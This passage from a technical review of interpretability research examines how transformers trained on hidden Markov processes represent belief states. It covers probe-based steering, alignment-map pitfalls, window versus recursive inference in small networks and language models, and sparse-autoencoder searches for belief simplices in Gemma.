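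Steering can fail in an extension of this example. Suppose the network reads s by subtracting a third channel, which also records d, from the first. A researcher's probe instead removes d using the second channel, which records d at a thousandth of its strength and so needs a weight of −1,000. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 falls almost entirely on the second channel and changes the first by about a millionth. The network's reading of s therefore hardly changes, even though the network uses s and the probe reads it perfectly. Adding 1 to the first channel would have raised both readings by 1.

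Haufe and colleagues call the weights for reading a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears across the channels a pattern. The pattern is the natural direction for writing. In the notation used here, it is

A = Cov(a) Wᵀ Cov(b̂)⁻¹

where Cov(a) is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov(b̂) that of the probe's readings. (For the three belief probabilities, which sum to one, two of them are enough.) Haufe and colleagues point out that this generally differs from the pseudoinverse, which is what Emneby and colleagues used for steering on Mess3. For a least-squares probe, the pattern lies in the plane given by the covariance between the activations and the belief. That is also the plane a ridge probe approaches as its penalty grows. Part of the ridge probe's success may therefore come from the penalty turning a reading direction into a writing direction.

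Haufe and colleagues also tested how well a classifier's weights recover the pattern of a simulated signal across 64 channels. Without regularisation, the weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and a ridge penalty raised this to 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99, with or without the penalty. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not make the weights interpretable.

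These results suggest keeping the least-squares probe on Mess3 and writing along its pattern, which would be an easy experiment to run. If that steered the network well, the fault would lie in how the edit was calculated, and the probe could still be trusted to read the belief. But the pattern includes everything that tends to vary with the belief. In Mess3 the last token accounts for most of the variation in the belief, so writing along the pattern would also alter much of the network's record of that token.

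### The direction that hardly varies

In the Mess3 network, 0.915 of the least-squares probe's squared weight is on one principal component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸. Its standard deviation is a billionth, compared with two or three for the useful directions. This could be a numerical artefact of layer normalisation. The explanation that follows is analysis that Emneby and colleagues did not test.

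Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 64 coordinates from each of them, so they sum to zero in every context, and the variance along the direction that weights them equally is exactly zero. Most networks also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which tilts the constant direction but doesn't remove it. Rounding makes the activations vary slightly along it. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, some 60 times the standard deviation of this component. If the network ran in single precision and Emneby and colleagues recorded the activations after normalisation, the component's variation is probably rounding error. A regression without a penalty would then have put most of its weight on this component.

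Even so, without that component the probe would probably still read something the network doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the seven components that hold over 99.9 per cent of the squared weight, and found no direction there that affected the output. Dropping the quietest component would leave 0.085 of the squared weight, about 99 per cent of it in the other six. Refitting the probe in double precision, without the directions that are constant apart from rounding error, would show how much of the result is an artefact.

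### Why the faithful fractal is bent

The least-squares probe reproduces the fractal Mess3 triangle almost perfectly, but its directions fail to steer the network. The ridge probe and DAS find directions that do steer it, though both distort the triangle visibly, each in a different way.

The log-probabilities that the softmax needs probably explain much of the distortion. The best linear map from these log-probabilities to the beliefs leaves an error of about 0.005 over the two-token contexts, similar to the 0.0032 for DAS and 0.0040 for the ridge probe. The two directions that the unembedding reads may therefore contain a curved version of the triangle, which the least-squares probe could straighten by adding small corrections from directions in the residual stream that the unembedding ignores. To test this, one could calculate the unembedding's two directions from its weights, without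 a search, and compare them with both planes.

This also limits what the successful steering shows. After the final normalisation, the network only has to turn the activation into next-token probabilities, so any edit that produces the right scores will pass the test, even if the network never used them as a belief. Editing the belief after an earlier layer would be more informative, because the later layers would have to carry the change through to the prediction.

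### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit may change the output as predicted, but in a way that never happens in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero in normal use.

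Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the value along the direction that mixes the first two units equally from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input were 5. But the signal normally travels through the third unit, which did not change. The edit instead took the difference between the two runs from the first unit and passed it to the second, which is normally inactive.

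To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore and checking whether the edit still works. In an MLP layer of GPT-2, removing that part reduced the effect of one edit from 47 to 14 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. They consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check would also reject the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They remove the ignored part of that direction and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but they do not rescale what remains to unit length, which an edit along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction. The check therefore cannot separate the two in the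 toy network, with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is not reliable in general. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden units' axes would swap the roles of the two directions in this example.

A more general check is whether the edited activation resembles anything the network produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including a form of DAS, move activations outside their natural range. This doesn't undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore the shift, but it can mislead if the shift switches on a unit that is normally off. In one of the paper's examples, adding the average difference between two classes flips the network's classification, but for some inputs the flip happens only through a unit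 that is inactive for every natural member of either class.

Emneby and colleagues tried to limit this risk by steering only towards beliefs inside the triangle. But steering towards a possible belief can still produce an activation that the network would not normally produce. By a rough estimate, the least-squares edit moves the lowest-variance component on the order of 100,000 standard deviations from its usual value. This was harmless only because the network ignores that component.

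Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with a new loss term, which pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a little of this term to the DAS loss brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. On an artificial task, the distance between the edited and natural distributions was 0.032 for an alignment trained on the ordinary DAS loss alone and 0.007 for one trained on a version of the new term alone. Interventions were over 99 per cent accurate with both. They caution that smaller shifts lower the risk without removing it. The idea would suit Mess3 well because the exact belief for every context is known, so one could compare each edited activation with natural activations from contexts whose true belief is close to the target.

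### Alignment maps that fit anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to isolate the variable. A more flexible map might find beliefs that a network stores in a curved form, but it could also find beliefs in a network that does not use them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and output an activation that gives that answer.

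They also trained such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks instead of rotations. On a task of working out which of two people received something, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out interventions, even in language models with random weights. In small untrained networks, the maps reached over 80 per cent on a task of comparing pairs of inputs. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy on the first task only in the fully trained language model.

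The same could happen with Mess3. An untrained transformer keeps a record of recent tokens, and a flexible enough map could calculate the belief from that record and then find an activation that gives the right prediction. The version of DAS that Emneby and colleagues used is far less flexible because it can only rotate the space and swap two coordinates. Its success is therefore more informative, but its failure is less informative because a network could use a belief that it stores in a curved form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both results.

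## Whether the network updates a belief or weighs recent tokens

When an edit to the belief changes the output as predicted, the later layers must be using something like the belief, but the edit doesn't show how the earlier layers computed it. A network could revise its belief with each token, as the ideal observer does, or it could add up separate contributions from a window of recent tokens. On Mess3, the two methods can give nearly the same predictions.

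### Revising a belief and adding up evidence

In the exact update, the effect of a token depends on what the observer already believes. In the additive alternative, a token's contribution depends only on which token it is and how long ago it came. The natural contribution for Mess3 is what the token would imply if the observer had seen nothing else. An A seen just now moves the belief in state 1 from 1/3 to α. Each later move of the machine shrinks that shift by a factor ζ = 1 − 3x, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix when x is below 1/3. The additive estimate is therefore

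belief in state i ≈ 1/3 + w₀ + ζw₁ + ζ²w₂ + …

where wₙ is α − 1/3 if the token n places back is state i's own, and (1 − α)/2 − 1/3 if it is not. The table compares the two methods for the noisier setting of x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Tokens so far | Exact belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
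| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A, B | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 |
| a long run of As | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The predictions are even closer than the beliefs. At this setting, the probability of a token is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in its state, so even the largest gap in the table, 0.108, changes a prediction by only 0.024. At the usual setting of x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the sum is much less accurate. After two As, it gives state 1 a probability of 1.29, which is above the maximum of 1.

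A single sum over tokens can't reproduce the ideal update exactly, because the update alternates between two operations. Taking in a token multiplies probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Accounting for the hidden process's next move averages probabilities, which is a weighted sum of the probabilities themselves, not of their logarithms. If the hidden state never changed, a sum of log-probabilities would be exact.

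Attention favours the additive method because a layer processes all positions at once. Position 10 cannot wait for position 9 to finish its belief within the same layer. A belief handed from each position to the next would advance one position per layer, and four layers are too few for ten tokens. What an attention head can do is add to position d the vector

A(d,1) v₁ + A(d,2) v₂ + … + A(d,d) v_d

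where the attention weights A are non-negative and sum to one, and the value vector v_s depends only on the residual stream at position s. In the first layer, that stream holds one token and its position. The weights can depend on the tokens too, but otherwise the head is limited to a weighted average of separate contributions.

Exact inference can also process tokens in parallel. The belief after ten tokens comes from a product of ten matrices, normalised once at the end. Neighbouring matrices can be multiplied in pairs, then the results multiplied in pairs, and so on, which takes four rounds. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses this idea in a new kind of layer for Gaussian beliefs, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. An ordinary transformer would need several layers to do this, and a way to multiply matrices inside them.

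### The fractal between attention and the MLP

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a first attention layer should compute if it does the best it can with separate contributions. They call the result a constrained belief:

r = π + the sum over positions s of [P(current state | token at s) − π]

Here π is the stationary distribution, and each bracket is the correction based on one token alone. The probability in the bracket is π T(z_s) Tᵈ⁻ˢ divided by the sum of the entries of π T(z_s), where T is the ordinary transition matrix and z_s is the token at position s. For Mess3, this gives the additive estimate above.

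The constrained beliefs form their own fractal. Each new token shrinks the previous sum towards the centre by the factor ζ and shifts it in one of three directions, so the pattern consists of three smaller, undistorted copies of itself. In the exact belief geometry, the copies are distorted because a token's effect depends on the earlier belief.

To test this, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer of width 64 for each pair of x and α values. The theory makes predictions about the weights as well as the activations. Attention to a token should fall by a factor of ζ with each further step back, whatever the tokens are. All the value vectors for one token should be parallel, and the three tokens' vectors should point to the corners of a triangle. Because attention weights must sum to one and powers of ζ do not, value vectors should be longer at positions that receive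 less attention. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the trained network matched all of these predictions. The embeddings were also parallel to the value vectors, as predicted, but the embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain this.

The most distinctive test used values of x above one third, where ζ is negative. At x = 0.5 the machine never stays in the same state, so an A one step back counts against state 1 and an A two steps back counts in its favour. A single head cannot produce these alternating signs, because its attention weights are never negative and its value vectors for A all point the same way. Networks with one head recovered an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads succeeded because one head handled even distances and the other handled odd distances, with value vectors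 pointing in opposite directions.

The MLP then stretches some regions of the constrained fractal and compresses others, which brings it close to the exact belief geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues did not find a formula for this step. In the published version of the paper, they extended the analysis to deeper networks, where later layers refine the representation further.

The fit is incomplete even where the theory works well. Both fractals are flat, but at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 the two leading principal components held only 89 per cent of the variance after attention and 77 per cent after the MLP. Adding a third component raised both to about 98 per cent. The evidence is also limited to predicted weights and activations agreeing with measured ones, and doesn't include edits to the constrained belief in a running network.

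### Where the constrained belief fails

The constrained formula matched the intermediate fractal closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6. It matched less well outside that range, where the standard test case (α = 0.85) falls. Simplex acknowledges that the fit is imperfect and says it has a few leads.

Double counting is a likely reason. Two As in a row often come from the same stay in state 1, so the second A adds less information than it would alone, but the formula counts it in full. For the additive estimate that is most accurate over long contexts, in the least-squares sense, the weights shrink to 0.47 of their value with each step at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, fairly close to the formula's 0.55. At the usual setting, the factor is 0.49 for the least-squares weights and 0.85 for the formula's, which therefore shrink much more slowly. When α is closer to one third, each token carries little information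 about the state, so consecutive tokens overlap less in the information they carry and the formula is nearly the best sum. This calculation ignores the MLP, which could correct some of the double counting afterwards, so a trained network's attention weights need not match either factor.

RRXOR is a harder case. Compared with the stationary distribution, knowing only that the latest token was a 0 raises the probability that the process has just made a first flip of 0 by one sixth, and lowers the probability that it has just made a first flip of 1 by the same amount. One step later the difference is gone, because after either flip the process is equally likely to be about to emit an XOR of 0 or of 1. Tokens before the latest therefore contribute nothing to the constrained belief, and the latest token alone gives even odds for the next one. Trained transformers predict RRXOR better than that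 by using combinations of tokens.

A team at a 2025 hackathon noticed this failure and examined a four-layer transformer trained on RRXOR. Attention decayed with distance in most heads of its last layer, though the theory gives no reason to expect this for RRXOR. In the Mess3 networks, that pattern appeared in the first layer. The RRXOR network's loss was still about 12 per cent above the minimum, so its heads may not have settled. Testing the account also requires locating the constrained belief at one point in the network and the exact belief at a later point. In RRXOR, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief geometry only from all the layers together, so there is no clear point where the exact belief replaces the constrained one.

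### A one-layer transformer and its window

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with the tokens rather than the beliefs. They distinguish two kinds of predictor that use only the last n tokens. A linear n-gram predictor gives each token at each position a fixed contribution to the output. A non-linear one has a separate output for every possible string of n tokens.

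They trained a transformer on sequences from an HMM with three states and three tokens. One layer with one head and width 64 was enough, and its attention fell mostly on about the last six tokens. They fitted a linear probe, R, from the residual stream to a list of the last eight tokens and calculated the best linear n-gram weights, W. If attention collects the tokens and a linear step then predicts from them, applying R and then W should match the network's own map from the residual stream to the output scores. After the attention layer, the two maps were almost identical. The gap between them shrank as the window grew and levelled off at about six tokens.

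This match could occur even if the network did not store the eight tokens separately. If attention kept only their weighted sum, which is two numbers, the probe R would reconstruct each token poorly. W would still combine those reconstructions into exactly the right sum, because least squares preserves any weighted sum of the tokens that the activations determine. The result would be the same if the stream held only a constrained belief of the kind Piotrowski and colleagues describe. The R² for each of the eight tokens would show whether the network stores them separately or keeps only their sum.

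A further comparison brings the accounts closer together. Dai and colleagues measured how well each predictor matched the network, as a cosine similarity.

| Window predictor | Match with the output map after attention | Match with the final output |
|---|---|---|
| linear, one contribution per token | rises to 0.95 | falls to 0.97 as the window grows |
| non-linear, one entry per string | levels off at 0.76 | about 1.0 |

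Attention therefore produces a sum of contributions from individual tokens, and the MLP makes the result depend on combinations of tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that an MLP can do this. For example, a hidden unit for the string A, B, A can count how many of the last three tokens match the string position by position, subtract two, and output the result only if it is positive, so the unit is active only for that string.

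A complete table built this way needs one unit per string. With three possible tokens, that means 243 units for strings of five tokens and 729 for strings of six. This network's MLP had 256 units, so it must use something more compact than a table for the full window. The exact belief is one candidate. A good table and an ideal observer make almost the same predictions, so matching the table's output does not show that the network contains a table.

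The network's attention span is also relevant to the double counting. If its HMM was symmetric, like Mess3, the entropies that Dai and colleagues report correspond to an α of about 0.70 and a ζ of about 0.91. With these values, the constrained formula would put 44 per cent of its weight on the last six tokens, and the best additive estimate would put 84 per cent there. The observed concentration fits the additive estimate better. Their other evidence about the span is harder to use because it is inconsistent with their main experiments. They report that slower mixing lengthens the window, as both formulas predict, but they equate slower mixing with higher transition entropy. In their main experiments, higher entropy goes with faster mixing.

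### Language models that learn the process from the prompt

Dai and colleagues then gave 12 pretrained open language models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, long sequences from 75 different four-state HMMs. This task is harder because the models have no HMM built into their weights and must work out the process from the prompt while also predicting it. The models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the HMM.

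They compared the models with several algorithms that also learn from the prompt. They ruled out Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates the HMM's parameters, because it did well on very short prompts and the models did not. That left the two n-gram predictors and the spectral method. The spectral method counts single tokens, pairs and triples, uses the counts to build an update matrix for each token, and revises a belief one token at a time. None of the three matched the models on every HMM.

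To look inside, they developed the Principal Activations Probe (PAP). At each layer, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on many sequences and record the residual stream vector a at a chosen position.
2. Find the first k principal components of these vectors, and store them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Fit a ridge regression from the k coordinates to a target r, such as the ideal belief or the output of one of the algorithms.

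The probe's estimate is r̂ = M Uᵀ(a − ā) + c, where ā is the average activation and M and c are the fitted weights and offset. The probe leaves out the low-variance directions, including the ones that made the unpenalised Mess3 probe useless for steering.

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researchers ran the model on one sequence and overwrote its activation at a single position, using a second sequence whose most likely state was different. They tried three such patches. The dimensions in the table are for a belief over four states with k = 8.

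| Patch | What it changes | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| full residual | the whole vector, copied from the second run | 2,048 |
| PCA subspace | only the leading components, copied from the second run | 8 |
| probe-inverse | the smallest edit that makes the probe read the second belief | 3 |

The probe-inverse edit, U M⁺(r₂ − r̂₁), has the same form as the steering edits on Mess3. Here r₂ is the target for the second sequence and r̂₁ is the probe's reading of the first. Each patch's score was how often the model's top prediction became the one that r₂ implies.

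The main experiments used Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. For an HMM with three states, a probe using nine components recovered the ideal belief well in the first few layers and in layers 20 to 26. With 243 components, the probe recovered it almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, and the points formed a noisy version of the belief fractal. Shuffling the beliefs tested whether the probe's fit was too flexible, but not whether the probe relied on recent tokens.

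They examined two contrasting HMMs in more detail. In the first, the state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine many of them. In the second, the latest token is almost enough to identify the state. For both HMMs, applying any of the three patches at later layers steered the output, including the three-dimensional one. Bigram predictions, which use only the latest token, were easy to decode for both, but patching them steered the model only for the second. Among the algorithms that learn from the prompt, the linear n-gram predictor with a window of four gave the most effective patches overall.

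### Reading the failed patches

In the slow, noisy process, a belief could be decoded from layers 0 to 2 of Qwen, but patching those layers had no effect, even when the patch replaced the whole vector. Dai and colleagues interpret this as information that is present but bypassed. A simpler explanation is that the patch changes only one position, so later attention layers can still read the earlier positions and rebuild the original belief. The result shows that the model doesn't need the copy of the belief at the patched position, but it may still need the same early computation at other positions.

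A successful edit in the last layers is also ambiguous, as it was on Mess3, because it may change a prediction rather than a belief. Dai and colleagues found that when these layers are read through the unembedding, most of the probability is already on the HMM's tokens.

The ideal belief could be decoded from OLMo-2-1B's activations with a high R², yet no patch worked, including the full one. The full patch after the last layer passes on the second run's own prediction, so it can fail only if that prediction already disagreed with the ideal one. The OLMo models predicted worst of the four families, and did worse still on prompts of 1,024 tokens or more. So OLMo-2-1B carries the information needed to work out the belief but does not turn it into good predictions, which means that a high R² is not enough to show that a model uses the belief. The failed patches are also not evidence that OLMo-2-1B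 is hard to steer in general.

### Do language models use a window?

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference" and instead learn approximations based on a finite window. They say this holds even where using older tokens would lower the loss. Their comparison of algorithms is weaker evidence for this than they suggest.

The spectral method was the only candidate tested that both works step by step and learns from the prompt. Another weakness is that it needs reliable counts of triples, which take a long prompt to collect. If its predictions are poor, patches based on them will match the model poorly, even if the model does revise a belief step by step using better estimates. Patching the ideal belief, which comes from exact step-by-step inference, did work. A direct test would use pairs of sequences that end in the same four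 tokens but lead to different ideal beliefs. A model with a four-token window would treat the two sequences alike, so a difference in how the model treats them would show that it uses older evidence.

Another of their experiments is better evidence against literal step-by-step revision. They replaced the activations at the positions just before the one making the prediction with activations from the second sequence, and left the predicting position unchanged. If the model formed each belief from the previous belief and the latest token, replacing only the previous position should transfer the second sequence's belief, at least at the layer where the next position reads it. That replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the previous four to six positions often did transfer the belief, especially in later layers and when the tokens were noisy. The model therefore seems to gather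 evidence from several positions at once. Each of those positions may already hold a summary of older tokens, so six positions may carry information from more than six tokens.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, reach the opposite conclusion about a nine-layer transformer. Each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, described in a header, and the transformer was trained on 20 predictions per sequence. The entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. On sequences of 30 and 50 predictions, the error rose to 0.0125 and 0.0288 bits. The error grew smoothly, with no jump after position 20, which they call strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position.

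A sliding window would also work the same way at every position. It would be nearly exact here because the transition matrices were random five-state matrices, which typically have a second eigenvalue of around 0.4, so only about 1 per cent of a shift in the belief remains after five moves. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a version without attention in its top two layers did well at the trained length but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50 predictions. Late attention is therefore essential for longer sequences, but it could be needed for either a window or a recursive algorithm.

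### One computation, described twice

In the small networks, the two accounts do not conflict because they describe the same numbers in different coordinates. The constrained belief is a linear function of the recent tokens, so a network that holds it after attention will look like a linear n-gram predictor when probed for tokens. Both teams find an additive result after attention and a more accurate, non-linear one after the MLP. Piotrowski and colleagues explain the directions and decay of the tokens' contributions, and Dai and colleagues show how few tokens are enough.

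A one-layer network also cannot show whether transformers weigh a window of recent tokens or revise a belief step by step, because it has no later layer in which one position could use another's finished belief. The two explanations do differ for deeper networks, but they are nearly impossible to tell apart on Mess3 because the influence of old tokens fades. A purely additive predictor cannot predict RRXOR well, but a lookup table of recent strings still could.

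A better process would keep old information important but easy to track. One candidate is the even process, a standard example in computational mechanics, in which 1s between two 0s always come in even numbers. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after an even number of 1s, and must be 1 after an odd number. An observer who revises a belief only has to switch between "even" and "odd". An observer with a six-token window can't tell which applies when all six tokens are 1s, which happens an eighth of the time. Its average loss is therefore about 0.022 nats per token higher, a difference large enough to see in the loss of a well-trained network.

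Good predictions on the even process would rule out the short window, but they would not show that the network revises its belief step by step. The network could instead find the last 0 and use its distance to tell whether the count of 1s is even. To test which method it uses, a researcher could flip the network's belief from "even" to "odd" at one position in a long run of 1s, leave the tokens unchanged, and check the predictions at later positions in that run. They should all flip if each belief is computed from the one before, and stay the same if each is computed directly from the tokens.

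## From planted processes to natural text

Computing an exact belief requires the matrices of the process that produced the tokens, and nobody has these for English. There is no agreed list of the latent states behind a newspaper article, let alone the probabilities of moving between them. Researchers therefore can't regress on the exact belief, subtract the ideal loss, or compare an intervention's result with the correct output. Labelling text by hand, for example by topic, helps only partly, because a label gives the state and not the belief.

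One way around this is to plant a hidden variable with known probabilities in otherwise ordinary text, as Jerpelea did in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Another is to search a trained language model for simplex shapes without any labels. Levinson (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Both methods start with a sparse autoencoder.

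### Sparse autoencoders

A common hypothesis holds that a language model represents far more properties of text than its residual stream has dimensions, each along its own direction, with only a few present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions without being told what they mean. As Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it, it turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers f, then rebuilds the activation from the list:

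f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty for each non-zero entry, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few directions, which are columns of W_dec. Each entry of f, with its direction, is a feature. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 of these autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The one Levinson used has 16,384 features for a residual stream of about 3,600 dimensions, and about 68 are active at a typical token.

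Researchers can also use a feature's direction to steer the model. Adding the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text pushes the output towards text in which that feature is normally active.

### A hidden ring in ordinary text

Jerpelea chose eight unrelated features of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their directions were nearly orthogonal, they rarely occurred together in natural text, and steering along any of them changed the model's output. These features became the eight states of a new hidden variable, arranged in a ring. At each token, the variable stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and moves to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it stays in a state for about 20 tokens on average. The teacher model generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens while Jerpelea steered it along the current state's direction. Later layers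 undid steering applied at only one layer, so Jerpelea applied it from layer 12 almost to the top.

An observer can compute the exact belief because the teacher reread the visible text from scratch at every token, so its memory held no trace of earlier steering. The next token therefore depends only on the text so far and the current state. The observer can run the teacher on the same text under each of the eight states and compute the probability of the actual next token under each one. The belief update is then the same as for Mess3, except that the emission probabilities change with the text.

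Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student from scratch on the documents alone. One control student learned from text by the same teacher without steering, and another learned from text with the same eight features and the same average stay in each state, but with jumps to any of the other seven states. Jerpelea used ridge probes to estimate the exact belief from each student's activations on unseen documents from the ring.

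| | Best R² for the belief | How often the likeliest state is right |
|---|---|---|
| student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| same features, jumps anywhere | 0.41 | 52% |
| no steering | low | above chance |
| ideal observer | 1 | 76% |

Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight features in the text, which a student can do without knowing how the states follow one another. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 gap between the top two rows to the ring. To check this, Jerpelea repeated the comparison on text before the variable's first switch, where knowing the ring should hardly help, and the two students' scores matched. This is a good check because a student that was simply the better network would have kept its lead there. Jerpelea seems to have trained only one student per corpus, though, so we don't know how much the gap normally varies between training runs.

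A few recent tokens are unlikely to explain the result. The ring's second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.985, so if each token gave only weak evidence, the last eight tokens would leave nearly 80 per cent of the variance in the slowest-fading direction unexplained. Jerpelea puts the evidence at only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token. The true unexplained share is lower because the observer often gets close to certainty. A regression on recent tokens would be worth adding.

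### The arrangement of beliefs and the arrangement of states

Jerpelea also asked how the student arranges the eight states themselves. In belief geometry, each point is a probability distribution, and certainty about one state is a corner. State geometry is the arrangement of those corners in the residual stream, for example whether the activations for state 3 lie closer to those for state 4 than to those for state 7. Studying it requires looking at the activations directly, because a belief probe cannot reveal it. A linear map can send eight points in almost any arrangement to the eight evenly spaced corners of a simplex, so a probe that fits well erases the differences in spacing.

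Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all the tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along their two leading principal components. In layers 9 to 11 the averages formed a ring in the right order. Jerpelea points out that this result is misleading, because for a few tokens after a switch the activations still carry traces of the previous state. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces pull the averages of neighbouring states closer together.

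The effect can be strong. Suppose the student represents the eight states as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each state's average is 80 per cent its own vector and 10 per cent each neighbour's. The squared distance between averages is then 1.00 for neighbouring states, 1.30 for states two steps apart and 1.32 for the rest. Plotted on their two leading principal components, the averages form a perfect ring in the right order, although the student's code for the states has no ring.

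The correction is to average only over text before the first switch, where there is no previous state to remember. The ring then disappeared from the leading components. Jerpelea went on to search for it in the other directions, by fitting

average for state i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

with free vectors u and v. At layer 11 this explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages. There are 2,520 different ways to arrange eight states in a ring, and Jerpelea fitted them all. The true order explained the most. For both control students it fell in the middle of the pack.

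The rank is more impressive than the 38 per cent, because the mean over all the ring orders is 29 per cent whatever the network has learned. Eight averages can vary in seven independent ways, and each ring order picks out two of them, so the mean has to be two sevenths.

The belief itself could also produce this result, a possibility Jerpelea does not discuss. Text from before the first switch contains no earlier state, but an observer reading it cannot know that no switch has happened. An observer who knows the ring will always keep some probability on the neighbouring states in case the variable has just moved. If a student stored this belief along eight unrelated directions, its averages would also lean towards their neighbours. The control student's would not, since its variable could have jumped anywhere. If the extra probability on each neighbour, compared with a distant state, were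 a tenth of the extra probability on the true state, the ring would explain 39 per cent of the variance. So the test shows that the student learned the ring, but perhaps only as part of its belief and not in how it arranges the states. Averaging only over tokens where the ideal belief is nearly certain would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Jerpelea did not intervene on the student and calls the evidence about the states correlational, so we don't know whether the student uses the belief to predict.

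### Searching for simplices in Gemma

Planting a variable shows that a transformer can learn one from realistic text, but it doesn't show much about the variables already in the text. Levinson searched for those in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, assuming that a belief over a few discrete states should appear as a simplex.

1. Sort the autoencoder's feature directions into 512 or 768 groups, so that the directions in a group lie near a shared low-dimensional subspace.
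2. At each token of ordinary web text where a group is active, add up the contributions of that group's features and ignore the rest.
3. Describe each resulting point as a weighted average of a few corners. A small network called AANet learns both the corners and the weights.
4. Keep the groups for which three or more corners give a clearly better fit and adding further corners helps little.

The weights are never negative and sum to one, like the probabilities in a belief. Thirteen groups passed the screening, and eleven of them were triangles. For comparison, Levinson divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed.

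In a small transformer trained on five parallel processes, where the right answer was known, the method found a separate group for each process, with R² between 0.31 and 0.89. But Levinson reports the results from the best of many settings, and Gemma has no known answer to use for choosing settings.

A group of features can form a triangle without encoding a mixture of anything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways features can cover a shape. A few features may each span the whole shape and be active together everywhere, or they may tile it, with each feature responding to its own patch. In the paper's experiments, autoencoders tended to do some of both. If three features merely tile a triangle, the weights may only record which feature is active.

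Levinson's main test is meant to exclude this. It predicts the log-probabilities of 50 next tokens, first from the weights and then from each single feature in the group, and counts the tokens for which the weights predict better than the best feature. It does this separately for points near a corner and points in the interior. The table gives the five groups that passed at least one version.

| Group | Features | Weights win, near a corner | Weights win, interior | Steering score |
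|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not scored |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not scored |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not scored |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not scored |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| eight other candidates | 4 to 26 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 16% | 0.118 to 0.356 |
| three random groups | 17 to 51 | 0 to 22% | 0% | 0.150 to 0.358 |

The paper's text says that none of the random groups passes either version, but the caption of its results table says that one passes in the interior. The table's entries support the text, since the weights lost for every token in all three random groups in the interior.

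### How much the five passes prove

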